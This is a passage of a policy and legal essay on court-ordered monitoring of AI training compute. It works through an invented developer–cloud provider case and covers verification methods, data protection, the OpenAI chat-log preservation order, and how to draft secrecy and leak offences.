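Denby can fill in the table easily if its own software assigns Larkhill's chips to jobs. If Larkhill rents the machines and organises the work itself, Denby may see 60,000 busy chips without knowing which ones belong to the same run.

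Measurements of network traffic could help identify which chips are working together. Chips training one model exchange data continually, and a provider can measure how much each machine sends, when, and to which others. If 30,000 chips communicated constantly with one another and hardly at all with the rest, they were probably working on one job. Traffic leaving the site could also show whether computers elsewhere took part. Providers already measure this traffic and sometimes charge for it.

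The amount of data one machine sends over a link should roughly match the amount the machine at the other end receives. A mismatch might mean a faulty counter or a missing record. But traffic volume is a poor measure of calculation, since two runs of the same size can generate very different amounts of traffic. A lack of traffic also doesn't prove that two groups of chips were working on separate models, because one group might generate training data for days and then send it to the other as a single file.

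An order should cover only the amount, timing and endpoints of traffic, because copying the data itself could amount to interception.

### Training logs

A training log normally shows when a run started, how large the model is and how much data it has processed. It can also show what a job was for, which the provider often can't see. In the illustration, the second large job might be training a separate model. If it is instead producing artificial training data for the first job, a rule like the EU's would count the computing power used by both, and the total would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 58 instead of day 93.

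Logs also allow an independent calculation of compute. Suppose Larkhill's log for the original 50 days shows one model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens. The Commission's rule of thumb gives this estimate:

6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just under the threshold. Spread over 72 million chip-hours, it implies utilisation of about 37%, which is believable. But if Denby's counters showed 45%, the chips would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP more than the logged total. The difference might come from failed experiments or calculations repeated to save memory, which the EU rules allow developers to leave out. It might also come from a run that Larkhill hadn't logged.

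Heim and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which customers declare what they are doing and the provider checks the declaration against its own data. This is much stronger than trusting either record alone, because anyone falsifying a log would have to make the model size, amount of data, running time and chip count agree with records on another company's computers.

The main drawback of the logs is that Larkhill holds them, so the regulator usually can't get them without revealing its investigation. They may also expose commercially valuable details, such as the size of an unreleased model. A regulator should normally ask for the logs only after the provider's records have failed to answer a specific question, and should request only the entries for the relevant run, not the developer's full history.

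### Code and data

Code and training data can show exactly how a developer built a model. They could prove, for instance, that a company had trained on biological data covered by a lower threshold, or had skipped a required safety test. Heim and colleagues found that providers don't normally inspect this material and, by design, usually can't.

Even with a full copy of the code, the authority would still have to establish that this was the code that ran. It could repeat part of the training and compare the results, but that takes expertise and a secure group of chips. It would then have to test the finished model to learn whether it was dangerous.

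Confidential computing might eventually make some of this monitoring unnecessary. Hardware that hides a customer's work from its provider could also produce a signed statement of one fact about that work, such as the dataset used, without revealing the rest. Suitable hardware, including Nvidia's H100, is already on sale, but Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had fully proved the method in commercial use. A court could accept such a statement if the developer offered one, but shouldn't assume that every provider can produce it.

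An order for code or data would be excessive in an ordinary threshold case. Larkhill's duty depended on the number of calculations, which the regulator can measure without reading Larkhill's software.

### How far to trust the readings

When the developer owns the hardware, the readings need more protection. Rahman and Tajdari recommend that chips produce readings their owner can't alter, and that the chips sign those readings so nobody can replace them on the way to the authority. When the monitoring software starts, it should also prove that nobody has modified it. Ansari's review of purpose-built compute meters cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be built into enough chips. A judge who makes an order in 2027 will therefore have to rely mostly on existing equipment.

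Using several independent sources is the best alternative. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of checks for governments that don't trust one another:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- separate sensors, such as power meters
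- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer is meant to provide meaningful evidence on its own, so that a failure in one needn't defeat the whole system. But Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. They consider the methods that rely on people closer to ready, though how well those work depends on whether staff are willing to tell the truth.

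A national court has some advantages over an international inspector. It can punish a provider for false readings, order several companies to produce records of the same run, and question an engineer under oath. The engineer might quickly explain a gap that would take months to resolve from power data. But interviewing Larkhill's staff would reveal any secret monitoring, so a regulator would usually start with Denby's staff.

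None of these checks on known data centres would find a cluster the authorities did not know about. Baker and colleagues treat hidden sites as a separate problem.

### Wording the request

An illustrative schedule to an order, which is not law anywhere, could read:

> For each day, the respondent must list every job that used at least 1,000 chips. For each job, it must state the number and type of chips, the start and end times, the chip-hours, and the number of operations, explaining how it measured or estimated them. It must also state the chip-hours that belong to no listed job and the electricity the cluster used.

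The limit of 1,000 chips would keep minor work out of the report. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is 3% of a 10^26 threshold. The line for unlisted chip-hours would still show an unusual number of small jobs. The judge should choose a lower limit if the threshold is 10^25 or the chips are faster.

Under the schedule, a provider reports measured operations where it has them and an estimate where it doesn't. A small provider therefore doesn't have to build an expensive new system for a case that billing records might resolve. The authority can also see which figures came from a counter and which from an assumption.

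If Denby's past logs and daily reports didn't resolve the case, the regulator could ask for traffic volumes to tell the jobs apart, or for Larkhill's own logs to learn what a job was for. It should return to the judge before doing either, because the evidence that justified a daily total might not justify collecting more revealing data.

### Does training compute still matter?

A critic could object that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. Lawmakers use it as a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers can also improve a model after training or find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute.

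*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, describes several ways a developer can get better results without changing the underlying model, such as letting it work longer on each question, connecting it to useful tools or giving it access to restricted data. It cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using between 1.5 and 2.5 times as many tokens. A court couldn't have predicted that result from a record of training compute.

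The gap could be much larger. In a hypothetical example in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more compute when answering. The second model would fall below both the EU and New York thresholds. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful for finding models that deserve attention but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own. Goemans and colleagues similarly want to supplement rules about models, not replace them.

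The same chip counts could cover part of the gap. In Larkhill's daily report, the line for answering users already records computing used after training. If a legislature attached a duty to very large amounts of inference, a monitoring order could measure that inference in almost the same way. The total would still reveal little about what users were asking the model to do, and recording individual questions to find out would intrude much more on privacy.

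Better training methods can bring capable models below a compute threshold. If a new method halved the computing needed for a given level of ability, a model that once took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train would take 7.5 × 10^25 and no longer trigger a duty that applies from 10^26 FLOP. A monitoring order would record the lower figure accurately, but the model would be just as capable. Lawmakers would therefore need to review the threshold regularly and require tests of what models can do, including some models below the threshold.

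## Protecting personal data and trade secrets

A compute monitoring order need not collect users' messages or developers' code, but even a daily count of chip-hours reveals commercial secrets. The judge should limit the data before collection starts, and set one date for collection to end and another for the authority to delete what it holds. In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order set no date for the retention to end or for the data to be deleted, and OpenAI's general duty to keep conversations lasted more than four months.

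### Who could be harmed

The developer has the most to lose from disclosure. In the invented Larkhill case, Denby's daily report showed one job using 30,000 chips and performing 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A rival who saw 60 such reports would know Larkhill had put about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP into a single job. If the chip count then fell to zero, the rival might guess that training had finished and bring forward its own launch.

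More detailed readings could reveal how a model is built. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around the power cable of the chip running it. A daily total is far too coarse for that. It is less clear what an expert could learn from months of readings taken every second.

An authority monitoring one company can work out other customers' computing use by subtraction. Suppose Larkhill shares a site with one other company, and the authority learns that the site used 3.36 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a day. Larkhill's 60,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would account for about 2.02 gigawatt-hours. The authority could infer from the remaining 1.34 that the other company, which is not under suspicion, was running about 40,000 chips.

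Job labels might reveal information about individual users, although the number of chips answering users does not. Engineers often give jobs descriptive names, and "fine-tune-st-marys-hospital" would identify a customer and hint at the data involved. Job records can also contain the username of the engineer who started each job and the time they signed in. These details would show who worked on a secret project and when, which isn't needed to measure a run.

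### Eight clauses for an order

The clauses in this table are illustrations. No law in force appears to apply them to orders for AI compute.

| Clause | Failure it prevents | Cost to the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent supplies only the data fields listed in the order | Officials gradually asking for more | A useful but unlisted reading needs a new application |
| The order can't require messages, code, training data or model weights | A measurement turning into interception or a search of files | The authority may not learn what a model was for |
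| The respondent turns raw readings into daily totals for each job before sending them | Raw readings exposing a model's design | Mistakes in the totals are harder to spot |
| The respondent leaves out other customers' usage | An investigation of one company exposing another | The totals can't be compared directly with the whole site's electricity bill |
| The authority uses the data only for the named investigation and shares it only with the judge's permission | Tax officials, trade negotiators or private litigants using the feed | Evidence of another offence may have to wait for a hearing |
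| The authority deletes the data 90 days after the case closes, including any appeal | A growing archive of training schedules | Officials can't compare the run with later ones |
| The authority records who opens the data, when and why | Staff looking out of curiosity or for money | Some administration, and another record to protect |
| An independent auditor checks compliance every year | The authority breaking the other rules unnoticed | Staff time, and one more person who sees the data |

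A closed list of fields protects personal data and trade secrets only if each field is narrow. A field for "other relevant information" or for job names would undermine that protection. Denby could replace each job name with a random label and keep the key that matches labels to names. Each label would have to stay the same for the whole run so that the authority could add up the daily totals.

Summarising the readings on site protects Larkhill's secrets best, but it means trusting Denby's arithmetic. Denby should therefore keep the raw readings under seal for perhaps 30 days, so that the court's expert can recalculate the totals for a few randomly chosen days. If the regulator tried to fine Larkhill over a faulty total, the raw readings might be its only defence, so Denby should not delete them during a dispute.

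The same expert could deal with the electricity problem by comparing the whole site's bill with all the customers' records at the data centre. The expert would then tell the authority only whether the figures matched.

### Confidential computing and usage figures

Cloud companies normally encrypt customers' files when storing them and when sending them across a network. However, an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before it can work on it, and someone who controls the machine could in principle then copy the data from its memory.

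Confidential computing closes that gap with a protected area inside the hardware. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer requests a signed statement from the hardware identifying its equipment and software. If the statement is satisfactory, the customer releases the decryption key, and the hardware decrypts the data only inside the protected area. If the machine's owner reads the protected memory from outside, it sees encrypted data.

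Lu explains that Amazon's staff can maintain its confidential system only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. Such a provider still knows which machines it assigned to a customer, when it switched them on and how much power they drew, and it can report all of this without a decryption key.

Detailed counts of a chip's operations can leak information about the work, so a confidential system may hide them from the provider. Denby might then have to report chip-hours and estimated utilisation, with a wider margin of error. An order should allow the less precise figure rather than require the provider to break the protection.

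### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copyright infringement. One of its claims was that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, so users' conversations were an obvious place to look for examples. In January 2025 the newspaper and other publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete.

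On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, "until further order of the Court". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required OpenAI to delete the logs.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It didn't affect users of the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose contracts meant that OpenAI never stored their data. OpenAI would normally have removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

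OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang worried that the deleted ones might be different, because a reader who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. On 16 May she left the order in place, although she accepted that it was still an open question whether it was proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein also refused to change it in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

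The two sides eventually negotiated an end to the general duty. On 9 October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which let OpenAI resume deleting most new data from 26 September, 136 days after the original order. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, many of them apparently small news sites.

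### Limits on a continuing duty

Wang had a good reason to act before settling every argument, since nobody can recover a conversation once OpenAI has erased it. But hundreds of millions of people used the service, and the general duty to preserve conversations lasted four and a half months without anyone resolving whether it was proportionate. The urgent compute order suggested earlier would avoid this, because Denby would save its logs for only a few days while the judge weighed the harm.

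Starting with the publishers' list of domains would have been much narrower, but it would have missed individual readers getting around a paywall, who were the judge's main concern. An investigator monitoring computing power has an easier task, because a training run large enough to matter needs thousands of chips and the order can name the cluster.

OpenAI knew about the order, had skilled lawyers and objected publicly. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise other companies to follow OpenAI's example by proposing limits on time, geography and groups of users. Larkhill couldn't propose limits on an order kept secret from it, so the judge must set them at the start. The order must have an end date, and a review after 30 days would let the judge stop the feed early if the data had already settled the question.

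The data already collected also remained in storage after collection stopped. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it still held user data from April to September. If a compute-monitoring order set no deletion date, an authority could similarly keep a developer's training history for years after the last data delivery.

Stored data also attracts new requests. In a related dispute, the publishers asked for a sample of ChatGPT logs, initially 1.4 billion conversations according to OpenAI. The court settled on 20 million. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers thought at most 0.006% of these, or 1,200 conversations, were likely to support their claim about copied articles.

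Stein upheld the demand in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he relied on three protections: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material. Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

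Those logs were at least relevant to the publishers' lawsuit. A store of compute readings would interest people with no connection to the original investigation, such as a competitor suing Larkhill over a patent. The law creating the order should keep the readings out of private lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. A competitor with a genuine claim could still ask Larkhill for the company's own records in the usual way.

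### Protecting the feed from thieves

A thief might try to reach the model through the connection that carries the readings, but sending only a daily summary makes that connection much easier to protect. The few lines of the report on Larkhill's cluster would fit easily into 10 kilobytes, while a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If the equipment physically couldn't send more than 10 kilobytes a day, stealing the model through it would take more than 200,000 years. Equipment that only carries data out would also stop an attacker from sending commands into the cluster through the connection. Neither precaution would work with a permanent connection that officials could use to explore the system.

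The authority could store the readings under code names and keep the real names of the developer and site on a separate system. Someone who stole only the readings would then have chip counts without knowing whose they were. An expert might still guess the developer from a count of 100,000 chips, since very few companies run that many.

#### Who should keep the raw readings

Leaving the raw readings with the respondent avoids creating a second store of them. OpenAI itself kept the conversations it had to preserve, and said that only a small, audited team could access them. The drawback is that the other side has to trust the company to handle the evidence properly.

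That trust has broken down in the copyright case. In July 2026, The New York Times accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). It also alleged that OpenAI had replaced millions of the logs the publishers requested and then removed so much text that the sample was "unusable". OpenAI denies breaking the preservation order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the accusations, and the two sides are still arguing about the evidence more than a year after the order.

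An independent custodian, such as a specialist company appointed by the court, could hold a copy instead, so that the respondent couldn't secretly change it and the authority couldn't browse through it. But the custodian would have to be paid and could be hacked. Edelson, a lawyer quoted in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, raised a similar concern about the publishers' lawyers, warning that lawyers have a poor record of securing data.

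When an independent provider is the respondent, a cheaper method should usually be enough. Each day, Denby would keep the raw file and send the court a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file. Nobody can work out the readings from the hash, but changing a single reading would produce a different hash. If a dispute arose months later, the court's expert could recalculate the hash and see whether Denby had altered the file. This wouldn't reveal readings that were already false when Denby sent the hash.

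A developer that owns its cluster has more opportunity and more reason to falsify the readings, so a custodian is worth the expense. The amount of data is manageable, since nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 chips would come to about 28 terabytes over 90 days. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy while the court held the key, so a thief would have to break into both.

### What EU law requires

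The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data about people, so it does not cover a count of Larkhill's chip-hours. An engineer's username or sign-in time would normally count as personal data. Under the GDPR, an organisation must have a legal basis for handling such data, collect no more than it needs for a stated purpose, keep it secure and delete it when the purpose ends. A separate directive with similar principles applies to police and prosecutors investigating crimes, and another regulation applies to the Commission.

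People can ask for their data to be erased, but a company can refuse if EU or member-state law requires it to keep the data. A properly drafted EU compute order would meet that condition. A US order wouldn't on its own, though the company might be able to rely on another exception for legal claims. Maatman and colleagues attribute the exclusion of European data from the OpenAI agreement to privacy compliance. An American judge who wanted readings from a data centre in Ireland could avoid most of this conflict by asking for totals without names.

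Trade secrets have their own protection under Article 78 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. It requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential business information, including source code, that they obtain under the Act. They may request only "strictly necessary" data, must protect it with effective cybersecurity and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer can't refuse a lawful request merely because the information is a trade secret.

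These duties would support several of the eight clauses, but Article 78 doesn't set a deletion date, require summaries on site or provide for an independent audit of who opened the data. It also lets authorities share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. That could help when a developer trains one model in several countries, but Larkhill's readings might then reach a government that its competitors find easier to influence.

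Article 78 covers information that authorities obtain under the AI Act. If a member state created a compute monitoring order in its own criminal law, the article might not apply to the readings, so the new law should repeat the article's protections and add the dates it lacks.

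## Drafting the disclosure offences

A compute monitoring law needs two separate crimes, one for revealing that an order exists and one for revealing what an authority learned under it. In the invented Larkhill case, a manager at Denby who warned Larkhill that the regulator was counting its chips would be *tipping off* the developer. An official who sold Denby's daily report to one of Larkhill's rivals would be *leaking* its data.

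The bans on tipping off and leaking should last for different periods, because tipping off harms the investigation and leaking harms Larkhill. A warning can do little damage once the regulator has closed its case, but the size and timing of Larkhill's training runs may be valuable to competitors for years.

### How three countries punish tipping off

The UK's account monitoring schedule has no disclosure offence of its own. A bank that reveals an order made under it may commit an offence under section 39 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, which protects terrorist investigations in general. A person commits that offence if they know or have reasonable cause to suspect that the police are conducting or planning such an investigation, and they disclose anything likely to prejudice it. Revealing an order is therefore not always a crime. For example, a bank clerk who mentioned one to the colleague responsible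 for carrying it out would be unlikely to prejudice the investigation.

Section 39 exempts lawyers who are advising a client or taking part in legal proceedings, unless they mean to further a crime. The exemption covers what a lawyer tells a client, but not what a bank tells its lawyer. The bank would have to argue that it had a reasonable excuse or that the conversation was harmless. Either argument should succeed, but a compute law should explicitly allow a company to tell its lawyer.

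Some disclosures by staff at banks and other regulated businesses fall instead under section 21D, which has a maximum sentence of two years rather than five. A compute law would be easier to follow with a single offence.

Police who notify a bank in advance can use an official form, *Notice of Application for an Account Monitoring Order* (2024). It gives the bank two business days to comment and warns that prejudicing the investigation carries up to five years in prison. It mentions neither the exemption for lawyers nor the defence of reasonable excuse, so an employee at a small company might be afraid to call a lawyer. The equivalent form for a compute provider should list everyone the company may tell.

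Australia's federal offence is stricter because the disclosure doesn't have to threaten the investigation. Someone who reveals a monitoring order to a person outside a permitted list, or for a purpose the list doesn't allow, can go to prison for five years, ten times the maximum for disobeying the order itself. The offence also covers information from which someone could infer that an order exists. If Denby told Larkhill that it had just installed new counters "for legal reasons", Denby might break an equivalent rule without mentioning an order.

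In the United States, section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act lets a court forbid a service provider from revealing a demand for a customer's records. The court must have reason to believe that disclosure would lead to one of five harms: danger to someone's safety, flight from prosecution, tampering with evidence, intimidation of witnesses, or some other serious damage to an investigation or delay to a trial. The section covers only demands made under that Act, so a new compute order would need its own secrecy rule.

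The FBI can also send companies a *national security letter*, which demands certain customer records without a judge's approval. A senior official can ban the company from revealing the letter.

| Rule | What makes disclosure punishable | Main exceptions and defences | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK section 39 | Knowing of an investigation, or having reasonable cause to suspect one, and disclosing something likely to prejudice it | Legal advisers; reasonable excuse; no reason to suspect that the disclosure would affect an investigation | Five years |
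| Australian monitoring order | Intentionally revealing the order, while at least reckless about the facts that make this unlawful | Lawyers; staff carrying out the order; courts; listed authorities | Five years |
| US section 2705(b) order | Wilfully disobeying the court, for criminal contempt | Whatever the court's order permits | None set in the section |
| US national security letter | Knowingly breaking the ban, with intent to obstruct an investigation or court case | Lawyers; people needed to comply; anyone else the FBI approves | Five years |

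### Free-speech challenges in the United States

Secrecy rules stop companies from speaking, so several companies have challenged them under the First Amendment. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FBI must go to court to justify the secrecy if the recipient of a national security letter objects. Congress later changed the law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the new version in 2017. The FBI now has 30 days to go to court after a company objects. That would be too slow for a compute order, because 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days.

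Appeals courts have rarely ruled on section 2705(b), according to a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act*. In 2020 the Third Circuit upheld a one-year non-disclosure order against a company that wanted to tell only its customer's bankruptcy trustee. The judges didn't think courts should have to assess whether particular people could keep a secret. On that reasoning, Denby probably couldn't insist on an exception for Larkhill's head lawyer.

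The best-known case began in January 2023, when prosecutors obtained a warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account and an order barring Twitter from telling him for 180 days. The trial judge found that a warning might lead him to destroy evidence or alert associates. The D.C. Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order and a $350,000 fine on Twitter for handing over the data three days late.

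X Corp. (2024), formerly Twitter, took the dispute to the Supreme Court. It pointed out that the government had publicly announced the investigations months before the warrant, and that Trump had no chance to claim privilege over any messages. One question in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* was whether a court must settle a company's free-speech challenge before making it hand over the data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2024, which left the ruling in place.

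X had more success with its next challenge, *In re Sealed Case* (2025). A magistrate judge had let prosecutors attach a secrecy order to any subpoena for user records that they issued in one investigation over the following year, as long as they decided that disclosure would be harmful. The D.C. Circuit held that the judge had to make that decision herself. Her two-line reasoning didn't explain how she could predict the harm from subpoenas that prosecutors had not yet written. The court left open whether a narrower order of this kind might be lawful, and it didn't decide X's free-speech claim.

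Likewise, if a compute law let officers serve an order on providers they discovered later, a judge should still decide whether each provider must keep the order secret.

### Apple's secret notice

A dispute in London concerns a different secret demand, the *technical capability notice*. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the UK's home secretary can use one to require a company to change its service so that the authorities can get access to data. The company can't reveal the notice without the home secretary's permission.

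In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice about its customers' encrypted data. Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the names of the parties secret, but the tribunal refused. According to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action* (2025), in July 2025 the judges still allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, and planned to hear the legal arguments on the basis of assumed facts.

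A member of the public also tried a freedom-of-information request, but in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information commissioner decided that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about the notice.

By then the secret was widely known. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) says that Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported a new order that autumn. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

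On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer keep the notice's existence secret. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers while the Home Office was refusing to comment. The notice's contents remain secret for now, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

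The ruling depends on an unusual series of leaks, so it doesn't give other companies a general right to reveal secret orders. But it does support two rules for a compute law: secrecy should end once the order is widely known, and it should bind officials as strictly as it binds the company.

### When an order should be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest when the respondent is an independent provider and the developer does not know about the order. For example, a warning from Denby might lead Larkhill to move the last 40 days of its run elsewhere.

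Even then, secrecy would mainly protect readings that didn't exist yet, because Larkhill can't undo the previous 50 days of computing and a warning wouldn't let it erase logs that Denby had already saved. To move the run, Larkhill would also have to find about 60,000 spare H100s at short notice. The judge should ask the regulator where the developer could realistically go, and refuse secrecy if the regulator has no answer.

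When the developer supplies the readings itself, as Meta would at Prometheus, a secrecy order would only stop it from telling other people. That might be justified if another company was training part of the same model and might destroy its records. Secrecy could also protect Meta's reputation if the suspicion proved wrong, but Meta could choose to say nothing without an order.

Secrecy can also hide abuse by officials. In September 2017 the US Justice Department demanded Google's records about Jason Foster, who led investigations for the Senate Judiciary Committee, including into misconduct at the department. The D.C. Circuit's *In re Application of the United States* (2026) describes how courts repeatedly extended a ban on telling him, so he learned about the demand only in October 2023. Foster's organisation, Empower Oversight, argues that the records could have exposed whistleblowers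 talking to Congress.

Empower asked to see prosecutors' reasons for wanting secrecy. In February 2026 the appeals court kept most of the prosecutors' applications sealed because they concerned a grand jury, but it let the trial judge consider whether a later report by the department's inspector general changed that conclusion. The court didn't find that prosecutors had acted improperly, but Foster still couldn't check their reasons more than eight years after the demand.

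A compute law should therefore treat secrecy as a separate request that the judge can refuse while still approving the monitoring. An illustrative offence, which is not law anywhere, could read:

> While a judge's secrecy direction is in force, a person who knows of it must not reveal the monitoring order to anyone outside the permitted group. A person who does so commits an offence if they intend to prejudice the investigation or know that the disclosure is likely to prejudice it.

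This requires more than the UK's "reasonable cause to suspect", under which someone who was merely careless can be convicted. The regulator could still fine a company that handled an order carelessly. The sentence should reflect the seriousness of the case. Larkhill faces only a civil fine, so it would be strange to imprison a Denby employee for five years for warning it. A fine would be enough in a civil case, with up to two years in prison if the investigation concerns a serious crime.

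#### An expiry date

The direction could last 30 days at first. A judge could renew it for 30 days at a time, but only on new evidence that a warning would still cause harm. In a civil case it should end no later than 180 days after the order, and the authority should then tell the developer what it collected and why. Foster's case shows why renewals need a limit. One-year extensions kept him uninformed for six years.

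Some criminal investigations take longer than 180 days. A judge could allow more time if the authority showed, for example, that it was about to arrest someone. A security-cleared lawyer should argue the developer's side at that hearing.

### Punishing leaks and misuse

The main US law against leaks of company data by federal officials is the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. It bans federal employees from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn at work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. It covers information about a company's "operations", which would probably include Larkhill's daily chip counts. Offenders lose their jobs and face a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a fine. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), the Fifth Circuit held that the employee must know the information is confidential.

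The Act has several gaps for a compute law to fill. It generally doesn't apply to state officials or to contractors, who might run the software that receives the feed. It punishes disclosure but not private use. An official who saw that Larkhill's run had stopped and bought shares in a competitor wouldn't have disclosed anything, though insider-trading law might apply. And the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the Act.

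Other laws cover some of these cases. A contractor who deliberately stole trade secrets for someone else's benefit could face up to ten years in prison under US law, but a careless one would not. In Britain, someone who unlawfully discloses business information that Ofcom obtained under its powers can face up to two years. An illustrative offence for compute readings could cover everyone on the receiving side:

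> A person who receives information under a monitoring order, or while working for someone who does, must not disclose it or use it for a purpose the order does not allow. A person who knowingly or recklessly breaks this rule commits an offence.

The maximum sentence might be five years for someone who acted for money and two years for anyone else. The offence shouldn't apply to Denby's ordinary billing records, which its staff handle every day and which its contract with Larkhill already protects. The offence should protect the readings until Larkhill publishes them or consents to their release, even if the tipping-off ban ended long before. The law should also let Larkhill claim compensation from the authority, since imprisoning an official wouldn't repay its losses.

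### Who may be told

Some people need to know about an order for it to work, and others need to know so that they can stop officials from abusing it. These illustrative exceptions would apply to both offences:

| Person or body | What they may learn | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent's lawyers | Everything the respondent knows | None; the respondent can call them before replying to the authority |
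| Engineers and contractors who build the feed | The cluster, data fields and delivery times | The respondent keeps a list of their names |
| Courts | Anything relevant to a case about the order | A private hearing if necessary |
| The legislature's oversight committee | The application, the order and any readings it needs | Secure handling, with no veto for the authority |
| An inspector general or similar watchdog | Evidence of suspected wrongdoing | The person reporting it reasonably believes it is true |
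| Investors and auditors | The financial effect on the company | A judge approves the wording if it might reveal the order |

The exception for legislators should be explicit. Two members of Congress told the UK tribunal that, according to Apple, the British government had let the company brief the US vice-president and attorney general but barred it from discussing the matter further with Congress. Governments may choose to inform the people most likely to agree with them, so the law should let the oversight committee demand the file.

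Whistleblowers need clearer protection than US trade-secret law gives them. That law gives immunity from trade-secret claims to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It probably doesn't protect them from punishment for breaking a court's secrecy order. If an analyst at the regulator found that her manager had hidden a log that would have cleared Larkhill by showing its chips at 30% utilisation, she should be able to take both the log and the application to a watchdog without risking prosecution under either offence.

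It is harder to decide whether the law should let her go to a newspaper. Publication might warn a developer that really was hiding a run, but a watchdog might ignore her. A reasonable compromise would be a defence for someone who revealed serious wrongdoing in the public interest after trying the official route. The defence could cover disclosing the order's existence and the misconduct, but not Larkhill's detailed readings.

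#### Duties to investors

A secrecy order could also conflict with a company's duties to its shareholders. Suppose Denby is listed on a US stock exchange and earns 40% of its revenue from a contract with Larkhill. If the regulator's case might end that contract, investors would want to know.

Denby could often stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the main US rule against securities fraud, although a misleading half-truth can. Denby would therefore risk liability if it told investors that it knew of no threat to its largest contract. The rules are stricter when a company sells new shares, because the sale documents must contain certain information.

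US rules on cyberattacks offer a partial solution. A listed company must normally report a serious attack promptly, but the attorney general can delay the report if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A compute law could let the judge make that decision within two business days. The judge might let Denby warn that it could lose a major customer without mentioning the order, or postpone the announcement for a short, fixed period. If neither option was acceptable, Denby might have to delay the share sale. The law should also protect Denby from investors' lawsuits over anything the judge had told it not to publish.

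### Publishing annual totals

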